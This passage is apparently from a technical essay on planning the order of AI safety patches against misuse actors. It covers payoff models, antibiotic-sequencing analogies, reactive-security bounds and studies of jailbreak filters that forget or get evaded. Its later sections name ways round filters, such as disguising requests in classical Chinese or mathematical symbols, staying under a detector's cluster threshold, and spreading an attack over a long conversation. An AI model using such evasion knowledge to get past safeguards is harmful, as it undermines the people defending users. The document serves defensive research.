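The first term in the brackets is what the actors gain this round, and the second is the least they can gain afterwards. The minimum runs over the patches the developer hasn't used yet. $V_{T+1}$ is zero because the count stops after the last round. Moving costs affect where the actors go, but the total excludes them because they don't offset any of the harm to victims.

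If every move is predictable, the developer learns nothing by watching and can write down the whole sequence in advance. If moves are partly random, and the developer can see where an actor has gone, it uses the average over her possible moves:

$$V_t(j, D) = \min_{a \notin D}\, \sum_i P_{ij}(D')\,\bigl[\,u_i(D') + V_{t+1}(i, D')\bigr].$$

Here $P_{ij}(D')$ is the probability that an actor at $j$ moves to $i$. The best second patch now depends on where she moved after the first, so the solution is a contingency plan.

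A fixed sequence can still be useful. *Optimal Treatment Strategies in the Context of 'Treatment for Prevention' against HIV-1* compares both kinds of plan for places with few laboratories. Doctors either change a patient's drugs in response to occasional tests or follow a schedule based on how the infection will probably develop. The schedule requires no tests and lets doctors change the drugs before resistance is detectable. A developer that can't see most of what misuse actors do has a similar reason to plan a fixed sequence.

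### Three methods and three patches

In this invented example, methods A, B and C have payoffs of 10, 7 and 6 a round. All actors start at A. They can move between A and B or between A and C, but not directly between B and C. They make at most one move a round, and only if it strictly increases their payoff. Patch P cuts A's payoff by 8, Q cuts B's by 5, and R cuts A's by 8, B's by 3 and C's by 1. No payoff falls below 0. The developer deploys two of the three patches, one a round, and each stays in effect once deployed.

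| Patches in force | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| P | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Q | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| R | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| P and Q | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| P and R | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Q and R | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Solving this backwards starts with round 2. If the developer began with P, the actors are at B, because 7 is the best payoff they can reach. Adding Q would leave them with 2 and adding R would leave them with 4, so Q is the better second patch. If the developer began with Q, the actors are still at A, and the best second patch is R, which leaves them with 5. If the developer began with R, the actors are at C and will gain 5 whichever patch comes next.

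Now go back to round 1 and add that round's gain. Starting with P gives $7 + 2 = 9$, starting with Q gives $10 + 5 = 15$ and starting with R gives $5 + 5 = 10$. The best plan is P, then Q. Here are all six orders:

| Order | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, then Q | move to B, 7 | stay at B, 2 | 9 |
| R, then Q | move to C, 5 | stay at C, 5 | 10 |
| R, then P | move to C, 5 | stay at C, 5 | 10 |
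| P, then R | move to B, 7 | stay at B, 4 | 11 |
| Q, then R | stay at A, 10 | move to C, 5 | 15 |
| Q, then P | stay at A, 10 | move to C, 6 | 16 |

The same two patches, P and Q, cost 9 in one order and 16 in the other. When P comes first, B is a trap. The actors enter it because it pays 1 more than C, and after Q they have no better method one move away. (An actor who saw Q coming would have gone to C.)

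A developer that minimises harm in the current round starts with R, because 5 is less than 7 or 10. It ends up with 10, one more than the best plan, even though R cuts every method at least as much as P does. This happens because R weakens B more than C, so the actors choose C over B, and neither of the remaining patches weakens C.

### When the order makes no difference

Steering actors depends on what limits their movement between methods. If patches keep working, payoffs depend only on which patches are in force, and any actor can switch between any two methods within a round at no cost, then the final state depends only on the final set of patches, except when payoffs tie.

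For the proof, let $D$ be the set in force after the last patch. An actor at method $j$ chooses the method $i$ with the largest $u_i(D) - c_{ij}$, which is the one with the largest $u_i(D)$ because every $c_{ij}$ is zero. This choice doesn't depend on $j$ or the order of the patches, so any two sequences that end with the same set leave her at the same method, unless methods tie for best. If she is already at one of the tied methods, she stays there, so the order can affect which method she uses but not what she gains from it.

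The matrix $P(D)$ also shows this. Under free movement, again ignoring ties, all its columns are identical because where actors go doesn't depend on where they were. Multiplying any set of shares by this matrix gives the same result, so history has no effect. *Steering Evolution with Sequential Therapy* (Nichol, Jeavons and colleagues, 2015) studies the opposite situation in bacteria. It represents evolution under a drug by a transition matrix and derives general results on *non-commutativity*, meaning that multiplying matrices in a different order can give a different result.

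In the invented example, free movement raises the actors' total gain from 9 to 13 when the order is P then Q. They still go to B in round 1, but after Q they move straight to C and gain 6. With Q then P, they also end at C and gain 6 in the last round, but their total is still 16 because they spent round 1 at A. So the order can affect the total even when it can't affect the final state, but only because some patches do more good when they start early.

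With free movement, the best total is 10, and the developer that thinks only about the current round gets it by starting with R. In other cases, this short-sighted approach can do worse than planning ahead. Suppose actors can gain 10 from either of two methods. One patch lowers both gains by 1, and two others each make one method worthless. The short-sighted developer starts with the patch that lowers both, and the actors gain 9 in each of two rounds. If the developer instead removes one method and then the other, they gain 10 and then nothing. Planning ahead can therefore reduce the actors' total gain even when the developer can't steer them.

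Steering requires some *path dependence*, which means that what actors can do next depends on what they did before. It arises when switching methods takes effort or money, or when actors have specialised skills. Someone who has spent months learning to disguise requests as fiction may not know how to split a task across several accounts. Bacteria are path-dependent by nature. In the model in *Risk-Averse Antibiotics Time Machine Problem* (Tuncer and Kocuk, 2025), at most one site in the gene can change at each step, so a bacterium can't jump to a distant form, however well it would grow there. Misuse actors can quickly lose their path dependence by sharing instructions.

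The order can also matter when the developer can withdraw patches, because the patches in force at the end then depend on when it deployed or lifted each one. Suppose it has deployed Q and then P, which is the wrong order, and the actors are at C, gaining 6 a round. In round 3 it lifts both patches, and the actors return to A for 10. In round 4 it restores P, and they move to B for 7. In round 5 it restores Q, and from then on they gain 2 a round. By the end of round 5 they have gained 19 since the patches were lifted, compared with 18 if the developer had left both in place. By the end of round 6 the totals are 21 and 24, so lifting and restoring the patches has reduced the actors' total gain. This still works only if the actors' movement is limited. If they could move freely, they would go back to C as soon as both patches were restored.

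*Reinforcement learning for adaptive control of phenotypically heterogeneous bacterial populations* found a similar tactic. It trained a program by trial and error to control antibiotic doses using only measurements of population growth. The program learned to pause the antibiotic and let the bacteria grow, which made them susceptible again. It controlled them better than an optimised schedule of fixed pulses. A developer can switch a filter off and on in much the same way, but would find safety training harder to reverse.

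### The cost to legitimate users

Patches also affect people who have done nothing wrong. A filter that blocks questions about malware hinders security staff, and an identity check turns away people who can't or won't show documents. Sandholm included the medical equivalent, side effects, in the payoffs of his game.

Let $\ell(D)$ be the cost per round to legitimate users when the patches in $D$ are in force. The developer adds it to the actors' gain in each round:

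$$V_t(j, D) = \min_{a \notin D}\,\bigl[\,u_{g(j,D')}(D') + \ell(D') + V_{t+1}\bigl(g(j,D'),\, D'\bigr)\bigr].$$

An early patch burdens legitimate users more than a late one because they put up with it for longer. In the invented example, suppose P imposes a burden of 1 unit a round on them and the other patches impose none. The total for P then Q is now $9 + 2 = 11$, while R then Q stays at 10 and becomes the best plan. P loses its advantage once its burden on legitimate users is more than half a unit a round greater than R's.

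The developer should also have the option to deploy nothing. Once the actors have moved to C in response to R, neither P nor Q reduces what they gain there. If both patches inconvenience legitimate users even slightly, the developer should stop after R.

The hard part is putting both kinds of harm on one scale. A developer can count refused requests and closed accounts, but it still has to decide how many blocked security questions are as bad as one successful fraud. A developer that doesn't want to make that comparison could instead set a limit on $\ell(D)$ and search only among sequences that stay within it. Choosing the limit is also a value judgement, but one that is easier to explain to users.

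### The harm accepted while waiting

P then Q is the best order overall in the example, but not for the people harmed in round 1. R would have limited the actors' gain to 5 in that round, while P lets them gain 7. The developer accepts 2 extra units of harm in round 1 to prevent 3 in the next round.

Patching P first is better only if the developer gives enough weight to the harm it prevents in round 2. If harm in round 2 has weight $w$ relative to harm in round 1, the total weighted harm is $7 + 2w$ for P then Q and $5 + 5w$ for R then Q, so R then Q is better when $w$ is below two thirds. Research on drug sequences uses a similar weight, called a discount factor. *Pervasive and diverse collateral sensitivity profiles inform optimal strategies* compares drug policies with discount factors from 0, which counts only the present step, to 0.99.

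The saving also depends on whether the second patch, Q, works on time. Suppose it does with probability $p$ and otherwise does nothing. If Q fails after P, the actors stay at B and gain 7 again, for a total of 14. If Q fails after R, the total is still 10, because the actors are at C. The expected total for P then Q is $14 - 5p$, which is below 10 only if $p$ is above 0.8. A developer that has yet to build Q should probably start with R.

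How sure the developer needs to be of the map varies widely from case to case. In the earlier case with methods A to E, the planned order cost 18 and reactive repair cost 31. If the map missed a move from C to E, the planned order would cost 32, only 1 more than reactive repair. The planned order would therefore be worth trying if the map had better than one chance in fourteen of being right.

Expected totals don't determine whether the delay is acceptable, however. P then Q is relatively easy to defend, because every developer with limited staff has to choose which problem to fix first. The order in the case with methods A to E is harder to defend, because the developer spends round 1 patching a method that nobody uses when it has a patch ready for the popular one. Removing a working patch to lure actors elsewhere is even harder to justify, since the developer reopens a route to harm that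 it had closed.

Medical practice offers some support for delaying a patch. Doctors try not to prescribe antibiotics for infections that will clear without them, partly to keep the drugs effective for later patients. *A game theoretic approach reveals that discretizing clinical information can reduce antibiotic misuse* treats a drug's effectiveness as a resource that runs out. It compares a myopic policy, which does the best for each patient in turn, with a socially optimal one, which maximises the total benefit to all patients over time. Anyone who accepts that a doctor may sometimes follow the socially optimal policy can't object on principle to every delayed patch. But a patient who goes without the drug now may need it later, whereas the victims of round 1 may get nothing from the delay.

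Under a third policy in the same paper, each physician does the best he can for all his own patients over time, given what the other physician does. AI companies could easily end up in the same position, each content to push misuse actors onto the others' models.

Strategic delay is also hard to trust, because the harm done while waiting is fairly certain, while the benefit is forecast by the company that gains from being slow. A company that is late with a patch could always claim that the delay was strategic, and it can't publish its plan as proof because misuse actors would read it too. It could give the plan to an outside auditor in advance, so that someone can later check whether the actors moved as predicted.

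A developer can also limit the harm it will accept in any one round, even if exceeding the limit would prevent more harm later. With a limit of 6 in the invented example, only the two orders that start with R remain. Such a limit makes most sense for methods that could help someone kill people, because no later patch can undo that harm or take back a finished weapon. With fraud and spam, a developer has more room to accept early harm in exchange for a lower total, though people are still harmed while they wait for a patch.

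### How hard the calculation is

The calculation is easy for small problems. Ten patches can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, but with 12 methods, dynamic programming checks only $12 \times 2^{10} = 12{,}288$ combinations of a method and a set of patches. With 20 patches, there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders and 12.6 million combinations, which is still manageable. With 40 patches, there are about 13 trillion combinations.

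These figures assume that all actors are at the same method. With five groups that differ in skill, each group can be at any of the 12 methods, so the number of possible positions grows from 12 to $12^5 = 248{,}832$. If actors move between methods with some probability, the developer has to track the share of the population at each method, and those shares can take infinitely many values.

The closest problem that researchers have analysed in detail is choosing the order of antibiotics. In *Rational Design of Antibiotic Treatment Plans* (2015), Mira, Crona and colleagues looked for drug sequences that would return resistant bacteria to their original form, the wild type. In their 2014 preprint, they describe a program that tried every sequence of up to six drugs, chosen from 15, and say they did not know whether an efficient method existed for longer sequences.

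Tran and Yang (2015), in *Antibiotics Time Machine is NP-hard*, answered that the general problem is *NP-hard*. This means that a fast method for solving every case would also solve a large class of famous problems for which nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In their version, all bacteria start in the wild type, and a doctor gives $N$ drugs in a row. The task is to choose the sequence that maximises

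$$s^{\top} M_N \cdots M_2 M_1\, s,$$

where $s$ is a column with a 1 for the wild type and 0 for every other form, and $M_n$ is the transition matrix of the $n$th drug. The result is the share of bacteria that are back in the wild type at the end.

Tran and Yang's proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a set of imaginary drugs. The puzzle has yes-or-no variables and conditions, each condition forbidding one combination of values for three of the variables. The task is to find values that break no condition.

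The opening drug splits the population into equal packets, one for each variable and one for each condition. Each condition has seven drugs, one for each combination of values that it allows. Each of these drugs moves the condition's own packet to safety and marks the packets of the condition's three variables with the chosen values. If an earlier drug marked one of those variable packets with the opposite value, that packet moves permanently to a "death" state. The closing drug returns the surviving packets to the wild type. The treatment has just enough steps for one drug per condition, so all the bacteria can return only if the puzzle has a solution. A quick way to find the best treatment would therefore also be a quick way to solve the puzzle.

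A doctor can repeat an antibiotic, and each drug normally replaces the one before, unlike the patches in the example. But patches that accumulate also lead to an NP-hard problem, even if actors can move freely between methods. Suppose every method is worth 1 to the actors and each patch makes some methods worthless. To find out whether $N$ patches can make every method worthless, the developer has to solve the *set cover* problem, which is NP-hard.

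Tran and Yang also point out that ordinary dynamic programming finds the best plan if there is only one bacterium and the doctor can check its form after each drug. The difficulty comes from having to give one sequence to a mixed population. Safety training has the same drawback because it affects all users at once. Account checks give a developer more flexibility because the developer can apply them to one group and not another.

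### Actors who go by experience

The recursion assumes that actors respond to how well each method works now. They may instead rely on what worked in the past and keep using a method for some time after a patch has ruined it. Computer scientists have studied how a planner should exploit such learners in repeated games, where both sides choose an action each round and the planner knows exactly how the learner learns.

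Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, considered a learner that always picks the action with the best total record so far. They proved that no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the planner's best result against this learner, unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions. This limit is fairly weak, because the proof concerns the difference between a perfect total and one that is a single unit lower. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved a much stronger limit for a common learning rule that gives each action a probability that rises exponentially with its past success. Against that rule, an efficient planner can't guarantee a result within a certain fixed loss per round of the best. They list some exceptions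 from earlier work, including games with two actions per side and learners with short memories.

The problem's difficulty depends on how the two sides' interests relate. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) extended the hardness result to a broad family of learners that rarely choose an action that has performed much worse than another so far. But they showed that the problem is easy in *zero-sum* games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, the planner can choose the best reply to the learner's current behaviour in each round. If the learner does about as well in the long run as the best single action would have done, the planner's average loss from not looking ahead shrinks towards zero.

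Measuring harm by the actors' gain makes the game between developer and actors zero-sum. If actors learned in this way and could switch freely, a developer that picked the best patch for the current round would lose little over a long period. This fits the earlier finding that free movement removes the opportunity to steer. The problem is harder when harm and gain differ, as when a fraud ruins the victim but earns the actor very little. However, these games let the planner change its action completely each round, so the results apply to patches that a developer can withdraw, but not directly to patches that accumulate.

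### Faster and approximate methods

Computers can still quickly solve many cases of some NP-hard problems. Kocuk (2020), in *Optimization Problems Involving Matrix Multiplication with Applications in Material Science and Biology*, searched for the best sequences of up to 15 drugs, using Mira and colleagues' data on 15 drugs and 16 forms of a gene. Trying every sequence of 15 would have taken an estimated $1.1 \times 10^{13}$ seconds, or about 350,000 years. *Mixed-integer programming* took an average of 147 seconds on a personal computer.

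The method represents each choice by a variable that is 1 if the doctor gives a given drug at a given step and 0 if not. Other variables track the share of bacteria in each form. The solver fixes some of the choices and calculates an upper limit on how well any sequence with those choices could do. If the limit is below the result of a sequence it has already found, the solver discards all of those sequences without checking them individually. A developer whose patches accumulate couldn't copy this formulation directly, because the formulation would need a matrix for every set of patches rather than one for each patch.

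Kocuk's results also show how much the value of a longer plan depends on how evolution is assumed to choose among beneficial mutations. He started from the gene with all four mutations and compared two versions of greedy evolution. If mutations that bring more growth are proportionally more likely, the best four-drug sequence has a 62 per cent chance of restoring the wild type, and allowing up to 15 drugs doesn't improve it. If all beneficial mutations are equally likely, the chance is 33 per cent with four drugs and 52 per cent with up to 15. A developer that knows misuse actors prefer better methods, but not how strongly, would likewise be unsure how far ahead to plan.

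Tuncer and Kocuk accounted for uncertainty in the transition matrices. Repeated growth measurements give slightly different matrices, and a sequence that works well on average can fail badly for some of them. They therefore looked for the sequence with the best average result in the worst cases. For one starting form and five drugs, the sequence with the best overall average restored the wild type with probability 0.55, but its average in the worst tenth of cases was 0.00. The sequence chosen for its worst-case results averaged 0.52 overall and 0.31 in the worst tenth.

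The same caution can change the choice between P and R. If Q works with probability 0.9, P then Q has an expected total of 9.5, slightly better than the 10 for R then Q. But if Q fails after P, the actors gain 14, so a developer that mainly wants to avoid bad outcomes would start with R.

There were far too many possible matrices to include them all, so Tuncer and Kocuk took a random sample and divided it into batches. They found the best sequence for each batch and tested it on the whole sample. The best of these test results comes from an actual sequence, while no single sequence could beat the average of the batches' own best results. The gap between the two figures limits how much better an undiscovered sequence could be, a guarantee that simpler shortcuts often lack.

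When a problem is too big even for this, researchers learn from simulations instead. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, a review of work on predicting and controlling evolution, describes several studies that chose drug sequences using dynamic decision models or reinforcement learning. Sandholm suggested related techniques for a treater who trusts its model of the disease, such as simulating many possible futures and gradually improving the plan. A developer could do the same with simulated misuse actors, though the program would learn to exploit any mistakes in the simulation.

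A developer could also plan only two or three patches ahead, deploy the first one, see where the actors go and then plan again. With 20 candidate patches, there are only $20 \times 19 \times 18 = 6{,}840$ ways to choose the next three in order. This approach would miss any trap that takes more patches to set up. But forecasts that far ahead are unreliable, and new models may change the payoffs and moves before a longer plan is complete.

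## Comparing a planned order with repairing each attack as it appears

A planned order of patches is worth using only if it works better than reactive repair, which requires no map of attack methods and no theory of how misuse actors choose between them. In the invented case with methods A to E, actors gained 31 in total under reactive repair and 18 under the planned order. A fair comparison needs a more competent reactive developer, because this one learned nothing from one attack to the next and never built a patch for E, the method actors used in three of the four rounds.

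### What a defender can achieve by learning from attacks

In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009), Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues analysed a defender who reacts to attacks on company computer networks. They agreed that chasing the latest bug is probably a bad strategy, and asked how well a defender could do by reacting to the whole record of past attacks.

Their model is a graph. Each node is a state of the system, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step from one state to another. An attack is a path through the graph, and the attacker collects a reward at every node on the path. The defender has a fixed budget $B$ to spread over the edges. If the defender spends $d(e)$ on edge $e$, an attacker who uses that edge pays $d(e)/w(e)$, where $w(e)$ measures how hard the edge is to defend.

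In each round, the defender first commits to an allocation. The attacker, who may know the allocation, then picks a path, pays the costs and collects the rewards. Afterwards the defender sees which edges the attacker used and how hard each one is to defend. It never sees the rewards and knows nothing about edges the attacker hasn't used yet.

The defender gives each edge it has seen in an attack the weight

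$$\beta^{-n(e)/w(e)},$$

where $n(e)$ is the number of past attacks that used the edge and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. It then divides the budget in proportion to the weights. Suppose $\beta = 1/2$ and there are two edges with $w = 1$, one used in three attacks and the other in one. Their weights are 8 and 2, so they get 80 and 20 per cent of the budget. Another attack on the second edge doubles its weight to 4 and raises its share to 33 per cent. A defender who chased the latest attack would have moved the whole budget there. In the paper's version, $\beta$ moves closer to 1 as the record grows, so later attacks shift the budget less.

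Barth and colleagues compared this rule with every fixed allocation $d^*$, including the best one that a defender with complete knowledge could have chosen. For any sequence of attacks $a_1, \dots, a_T$,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{profit}(a_t, d_t) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{profit}(a_t, d^*) \;\le\; B\sqrt{\frac{\log |E|}{2T}} + \frac{B\left(\log |E| + \overline{w^{-1}}\right)}{T}.$$

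The left side is how much more the attacker earns per round against the learning defender than the same attacks would have earned against $d^*$. On the right, $|E|$ is the number of edges and $\overline{w^{-1}}$ is the average of $1/w(e)$. With ten edges that all have $w = 1$, the right side is 14 per cent of the budget after 100 rounds and 1.1 per cent after 10,000.

Barth and colleagues proved that no reactive rule can close the gap much faster in every case. Their proof uses an attacker who tosses a coin each round to choose between two edges. Past attacks then don't help predict the next one, but by the end one edge will usually have been attacked more often. A defender who had happened to put the whole budget on that edge would have done slightly better than a reactive one.

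Reactive defence can also beat a proactive defence that rests on bad information. Suppose the attacker's whole reward is at one of 20 nodes that look identical to the defender. A proactive defender can only spread the budget evenly, which gives the attacker 20 times the return on her costs that she would get against a fully informed defender. A reactive defender learns where the reward is by watching the attacks. A planned patch sequence shares the proactive defender's weakness because it depends on the developer's estimates of what each method is worth.

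The result depends on two main conditions. The first is that no single attack is catastrophic, since the defender learns only by surviving attacks. The second is that the budget is liquid, meaning the defender can move it at no cost. A developer can reassign investigators this way, but it can't move the money it spent on last month's safety training to something else. The model also assumes that the attacker's costs rise smoothly with the defender's spending. Barth and colleagues acknowledged that a single patch works more like a step, and deliberately left out the patch-by-patch contest.

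Their comparison also leaves out steering. The attacker starts every round from the same node, so nothing she did earlier limits what she can do now. This resembles the case where actors move freely and the order of lasting patches doesn't affect where they end up. The bound also takes the attacks as given, so it evaluates $d^*$ against the attacks that happened and ignores any different attacks that $d^*$ would have provoked. This isn't a problem for a worst-case plan, because attackers choosing their best reply to $d^*$ would do at least as well against it as the recorded attacks did. But a planned patch sequence helps only by changing which attacks come next, so a developer can't use the theorem to determine whether such a sequence would beat reactive repair.

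### Closing every attack on a list

Majumdar and Chavan treat repairs as steps that either stop an attack or don't. Their guarantee for a list of $N$ attacks rests on the conditions given earlier: persistent discovery, with a chance of at least $\varepsilon$ a round for each open attack, effective repair, and retention. If $T$ is the round in which the last attack closes, then

$$P(T > t) \le N(1-\varepsilon)^t.$$

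An open attack goes undiscovered in a round with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, so it remains open after $t$ rounds with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Retention ensures that a closed attack never reopens. The probability that at least one of the $N$ attacks remains open is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, which gives the bound.

With 100 attacks and a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the developer can be 99 per cent sure of finishing within 180 rounds. Capping the bound at 1 in each round and summing over all rounds gives an expected time of at most about 110 rounds. The simpler limit of $N/\varepsilon$ gives 2,000 rounds.

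The proof doesn't depend on the order in which attacks are discovered or repaired. A developer that meets the three conditions will finish the list even without a plan. However, the theorem measures only rounds, not harm, so a trivial attack left open counts as much as one that helps somebody build a weapon. And if the developer discovers an attack through an incident report, the attack has already harmed somebody.

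A testing team that checks an old class of attack less and less often can easily lose persistent discovery, and may never find every attack in that class. If the chance of finding an attack in round $t$ is $1/t$, the chances shrink towards zero but add up to infinity, which Majumdar and Chavan show is enough for the developer to find the attack eventually. If the chance is $1/t^2$ from round 2 onwards, the sum is finite, and the attack has a 50 per cent chance of staying hidden forever.

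The list of attacks can also grow. A model that accepts longer conversations is open to attacks that would not fit into shorter ones, and new tools bring new attacks. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the developer will still eventually close each attack, provided it stays discoverable. But the attacks may never all be closed at the same time. If a new attack appears every round and the developer closes it one round later, there is always one open, even though none lasts long. Greedy actors who can move freely between attacks would use the newest one.

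### Narrow and general patches

A patch may stop one prompt or a whole family of related prompts. Majumdar and Chavan compare these two kinds of patch in a simple model in which the developer comes across one random attack each round, which may be one it has already closed. Suppose there are 100 attacks in ten families of ten.

If each repair covers only the attack discovered, then with $k$ attacks still open the developer has a $k/100$ chance of finding one of them, and waits $100/k$ rounds on average. Adding these waits from $k = 100$ down to $k = 1$ gives

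$$100\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{100}\right) \approx 519 \text{ rounds}.$$

The first 50 attacks take only 69 of those rounds, and the very last one takes 100. If each repair covers the whole family, the same reasoning applied to ten families gives

$$10\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{10}\right) \approx 29 \text{ rounds}.$$

General repairs can be unreliable and still take less time. If each one clears the family only half the time and otherwise does nothing, the expected time doubles to 59 rounds, still far below 519.

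A developer using general patches without a plan can patch all 100 attacks in less than a third of the rounds that any planned order of narrow patches would need. Narrow patches fix one attack per round, so they take 100 rounds even if the developer knows every attack from the start and never wastes a round.

Finishing the list is not the aim of steering, though, since a trap can limit harm while many methods stay open. The case with methods A to E allows a comparison in terms of the actors' total gain over four rounds:

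| Patches the developer can deploy | Reactive repair | Best planned order |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, each separately | 31 | 18 |
| The same, plus one for E | 15 | 14 |
| A, C, and one that stops both B and E | 7 | 7 |

In the second row, the reactive developer patches A, then B, then E. The actors gain 7 at B and 8 at E, and then nothing. A planner would patch E before B, which keeps the actors at B for another round and reduces their total gain by 1. In the third row, the developer patches A, the actors move to B, and the next patch removes both B and the escape from it, so planning saves nothing.

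The order matters most when the developer has no patch for a method that works well for misuse actors and has to keep them away from it. If the developer can build that patch, or extend an existing one to cover the method, doing so usually helps more than finding a clever order. But broad patches can burden legitimate users more, and a developer that rejects a broad filter for that reason still has to choose the order of its narrower ones.

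### Whether patches last

Each round of safety training changes the same model, so a new patch can undo an old one. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) tested this by training Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model, to avoid three kinds of harmful output in turn. The model's toxic rate was 43 per cent after a patch for toxic language alone, and 85 per cent after training on the other two problems as well. Freezing the earlier patches and adding the later ones on top did not help, and the toxic rate reached 93 per cent. The latest patch worked well with both methods, with safety rates of 94 and 100 per cent on the third problem.

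A developer that checked only the newest patch would have seen that it worked, but would have missed that an attack method previously marked as closed was open again.

Forgetting can change which order is best. Suppose that, in the example with methods A, B and C and patches P, Q and R, each patch undoes the one before. Without forgetting, the best order was P then Q, which held the actors' total gain to 9. Now P stops working when Q arrives, so the actors return from B to A and gain 10 from it again. Their total rises to 17, and no order gives them more. The best orders are now P then R and R then P, which each hold the total to 11, because both patches weaken A and the actors never get it back. If patches fade, the developer should look for patches that weaken the same methods, and should deploy the most important patch late.

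Defences can also weaken when someone other than the developer trains the model further. *MetaDefense* (2025) compared defences on a small Qwen model against attackers who fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on their own examples. Attacks on five earlier defences succeeded 54 to 65 per cent of the time after 20 passes through the attackers' data, and 69 to 75 per cent after 100 passes. The paper's own method kept the rate below 2.5 per cent throughout. The five earlier defences were already weak after 20 passes, so the experiment is better evidence that they fail against fine-tuning than that they weaken as it continues.

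Some newer methods explicitly aim to retain resistance to earlier attacks. *COPA* (2026) trains a defence against a series of *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads. The defence is a small add-on, and the original model stays unchanged. After each stage, the defence must resist the newest kind of attack and all the earlier kinds, and the designers also want it to resist kinds it has never seen.

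The most useful measurements come from a filter in commercial use at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which repeatedly retrains a small model to screen conversations. Between April and June 2026, the filter learned six new threats one after another. It was scored out of 100 on each, losing points for missing attacks and for blocking harmless content. On the first threat, harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, it scored 73 before its repair and 96.7 just after. Its score stayed at or above 95 through the next five repairs, ending at 96.2. The repairs for the next four threats held up just as well.

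The developers achieved this by retraining the original base model for each update on the examples kept from every round, rather than training the latest version further. They also released an update automatically only if it scored at least 95 on the new threat and lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Retraining from the base model takes little compute for a filter with 1.7 billion parameters, but it would take a great deal for a large general model. Sangfor employees co-wrote the paper, so independent tests would be welcome.

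One of their results complicates planning because a patch made an unpatched method slightly more rewarding. In the fifth round, an extra training stage raised the filter's score on every threat it had already learned, but lowered its score from 73 to 69 on requests disguised as mathematical symbols, a threat it had not yet been trained on. A planner that assumes each patch can only lower attackers' payoffs would miss this effect.

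To check that old attacks stay blocked, Majumdar and Chavan propose testing every filter update on a growing collection of known attacks. Each update would also have to let through a collection of harmless prompts, so a filter that blocks everything would fail. Models respond partly at random, so seeing an old attack fail once is very weak evidence that it is blocked. To be 95 per cent confident that an old attack now works less than 1 per cent of the time, a developer would have to see it fail about 300 times in a row.

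### How quickly developers can repair

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed relying on fast repair because researchers kept breaking supposedly robust defences within hours of release. They tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

The researchers used six jailbreak strategies and gave the defence one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example with different harmful requests, and the researchers trained an input filter on these and on harmless prompts. New attacks using the same strategies became more than 240 times less likely to succeed. Altered versions, such as one that used Morse code instead of a simple letter-substitution code, became more than 15 times less likely to succeed.

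With the imitations, the average success rate across both kinds of attack was about 1.3 per cent, compared with 12 per cent without them. Adding imitations is a practical way to make a narrow patch more general. The same study tested a narrower kind of patch, a set of text patterns for the filter to match. It worked well on the kinds of attack used to develop it, but lost much more of its effect on the altered versions.

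Those experiments used models from 2024 and did not measure delays in real operations, but Ming and colleagues did. Their system closed a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, while the company's staff had previously needed 40 to 90 hours. It closed 14 of 15 new threats over two months. Staff had to handle the other one, an attack in a language with little training data, after two failed attempts.

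However, these hours don't include the time before anyone noticed the threat. To find new harmful topics, the system looks for conversations unlike anything in its training data, and alerts staff only when at least 30 of them form a cluster. A careful actor who sends ten messages won't trigger it. The system also handles only single requests or single exchanges, so it would miss an attack spread over a long conversation.

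Detecting an attack can matter more than repairing it quickly. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes another filter that updates itself when it detects unusual prompts, and reports little forgetting after repeated updates. When Ming and colleagues tested that method on their six threats, its detector missed two of them entirely because the requests looked like ordinary text, so the filter never began adapting to those two.

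Attackers also get faster. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) model unpatched software vulnerabilities as a queue, which each vulnerability leaves when somebody patches or exploits it. They find that automation can increase the rate of successful attacks even if it speeds up both sides equally. For example, suppose ten vulnerabilities appear each month and attackers exploit a fifth of them before the patch arrives. If discovery, attack and repair all become three times as fast, thirty vulnerabilities appear each month and attackers still exploit a fifth, so successful attacks rise from two a month to six.

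Repairing attacks within a day still weakens the case for planning the order. If misuse actors take a week to move to a new method, a developer that can build a patch in a day is closer to the second row of the table, where planning saves 1, than to the first, where it saves 13. But fast repair has the same limit as reactive security in general. Peng and colleagues warned that fast repair may be inadequate when a single harmful answer can do great damage, because the developer learns about the attack too late.

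### Why replaying old attacks can mislead

A developer can compare a planned order with its usual repairs by replaying past attacks from its logs against each set of patches and counting how many would have worked. But actors chose those attacks while the old patches were in force, and they would have chosen differently under new ones.

In the earlier example, methods A, B and C give actors payoffs of 10, 7 and 6. Suppose patch P now cuts A's payoff by 9 instead of 8, so A yields 1 under P and 2 under R. Every attack in the log uses A, so P looks better than R in a replay. In live use, greedy actors respond to P by moving to B, where they gain 7. Under R they move to C and gain only 5, so the replay ranks the two patches in the wrong order for that round.

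If only a share $f$ of the actors respond and the rest stay at A, the average gain is $1 + 6f$ under P and $2 + 3f$ under R. The replay ranks P and R correctly as long as fewer than a third of the actors respond. Because actors take time to respond, the replay can be a reasonable guide for the first few hours after a patch but a poor one a month later.

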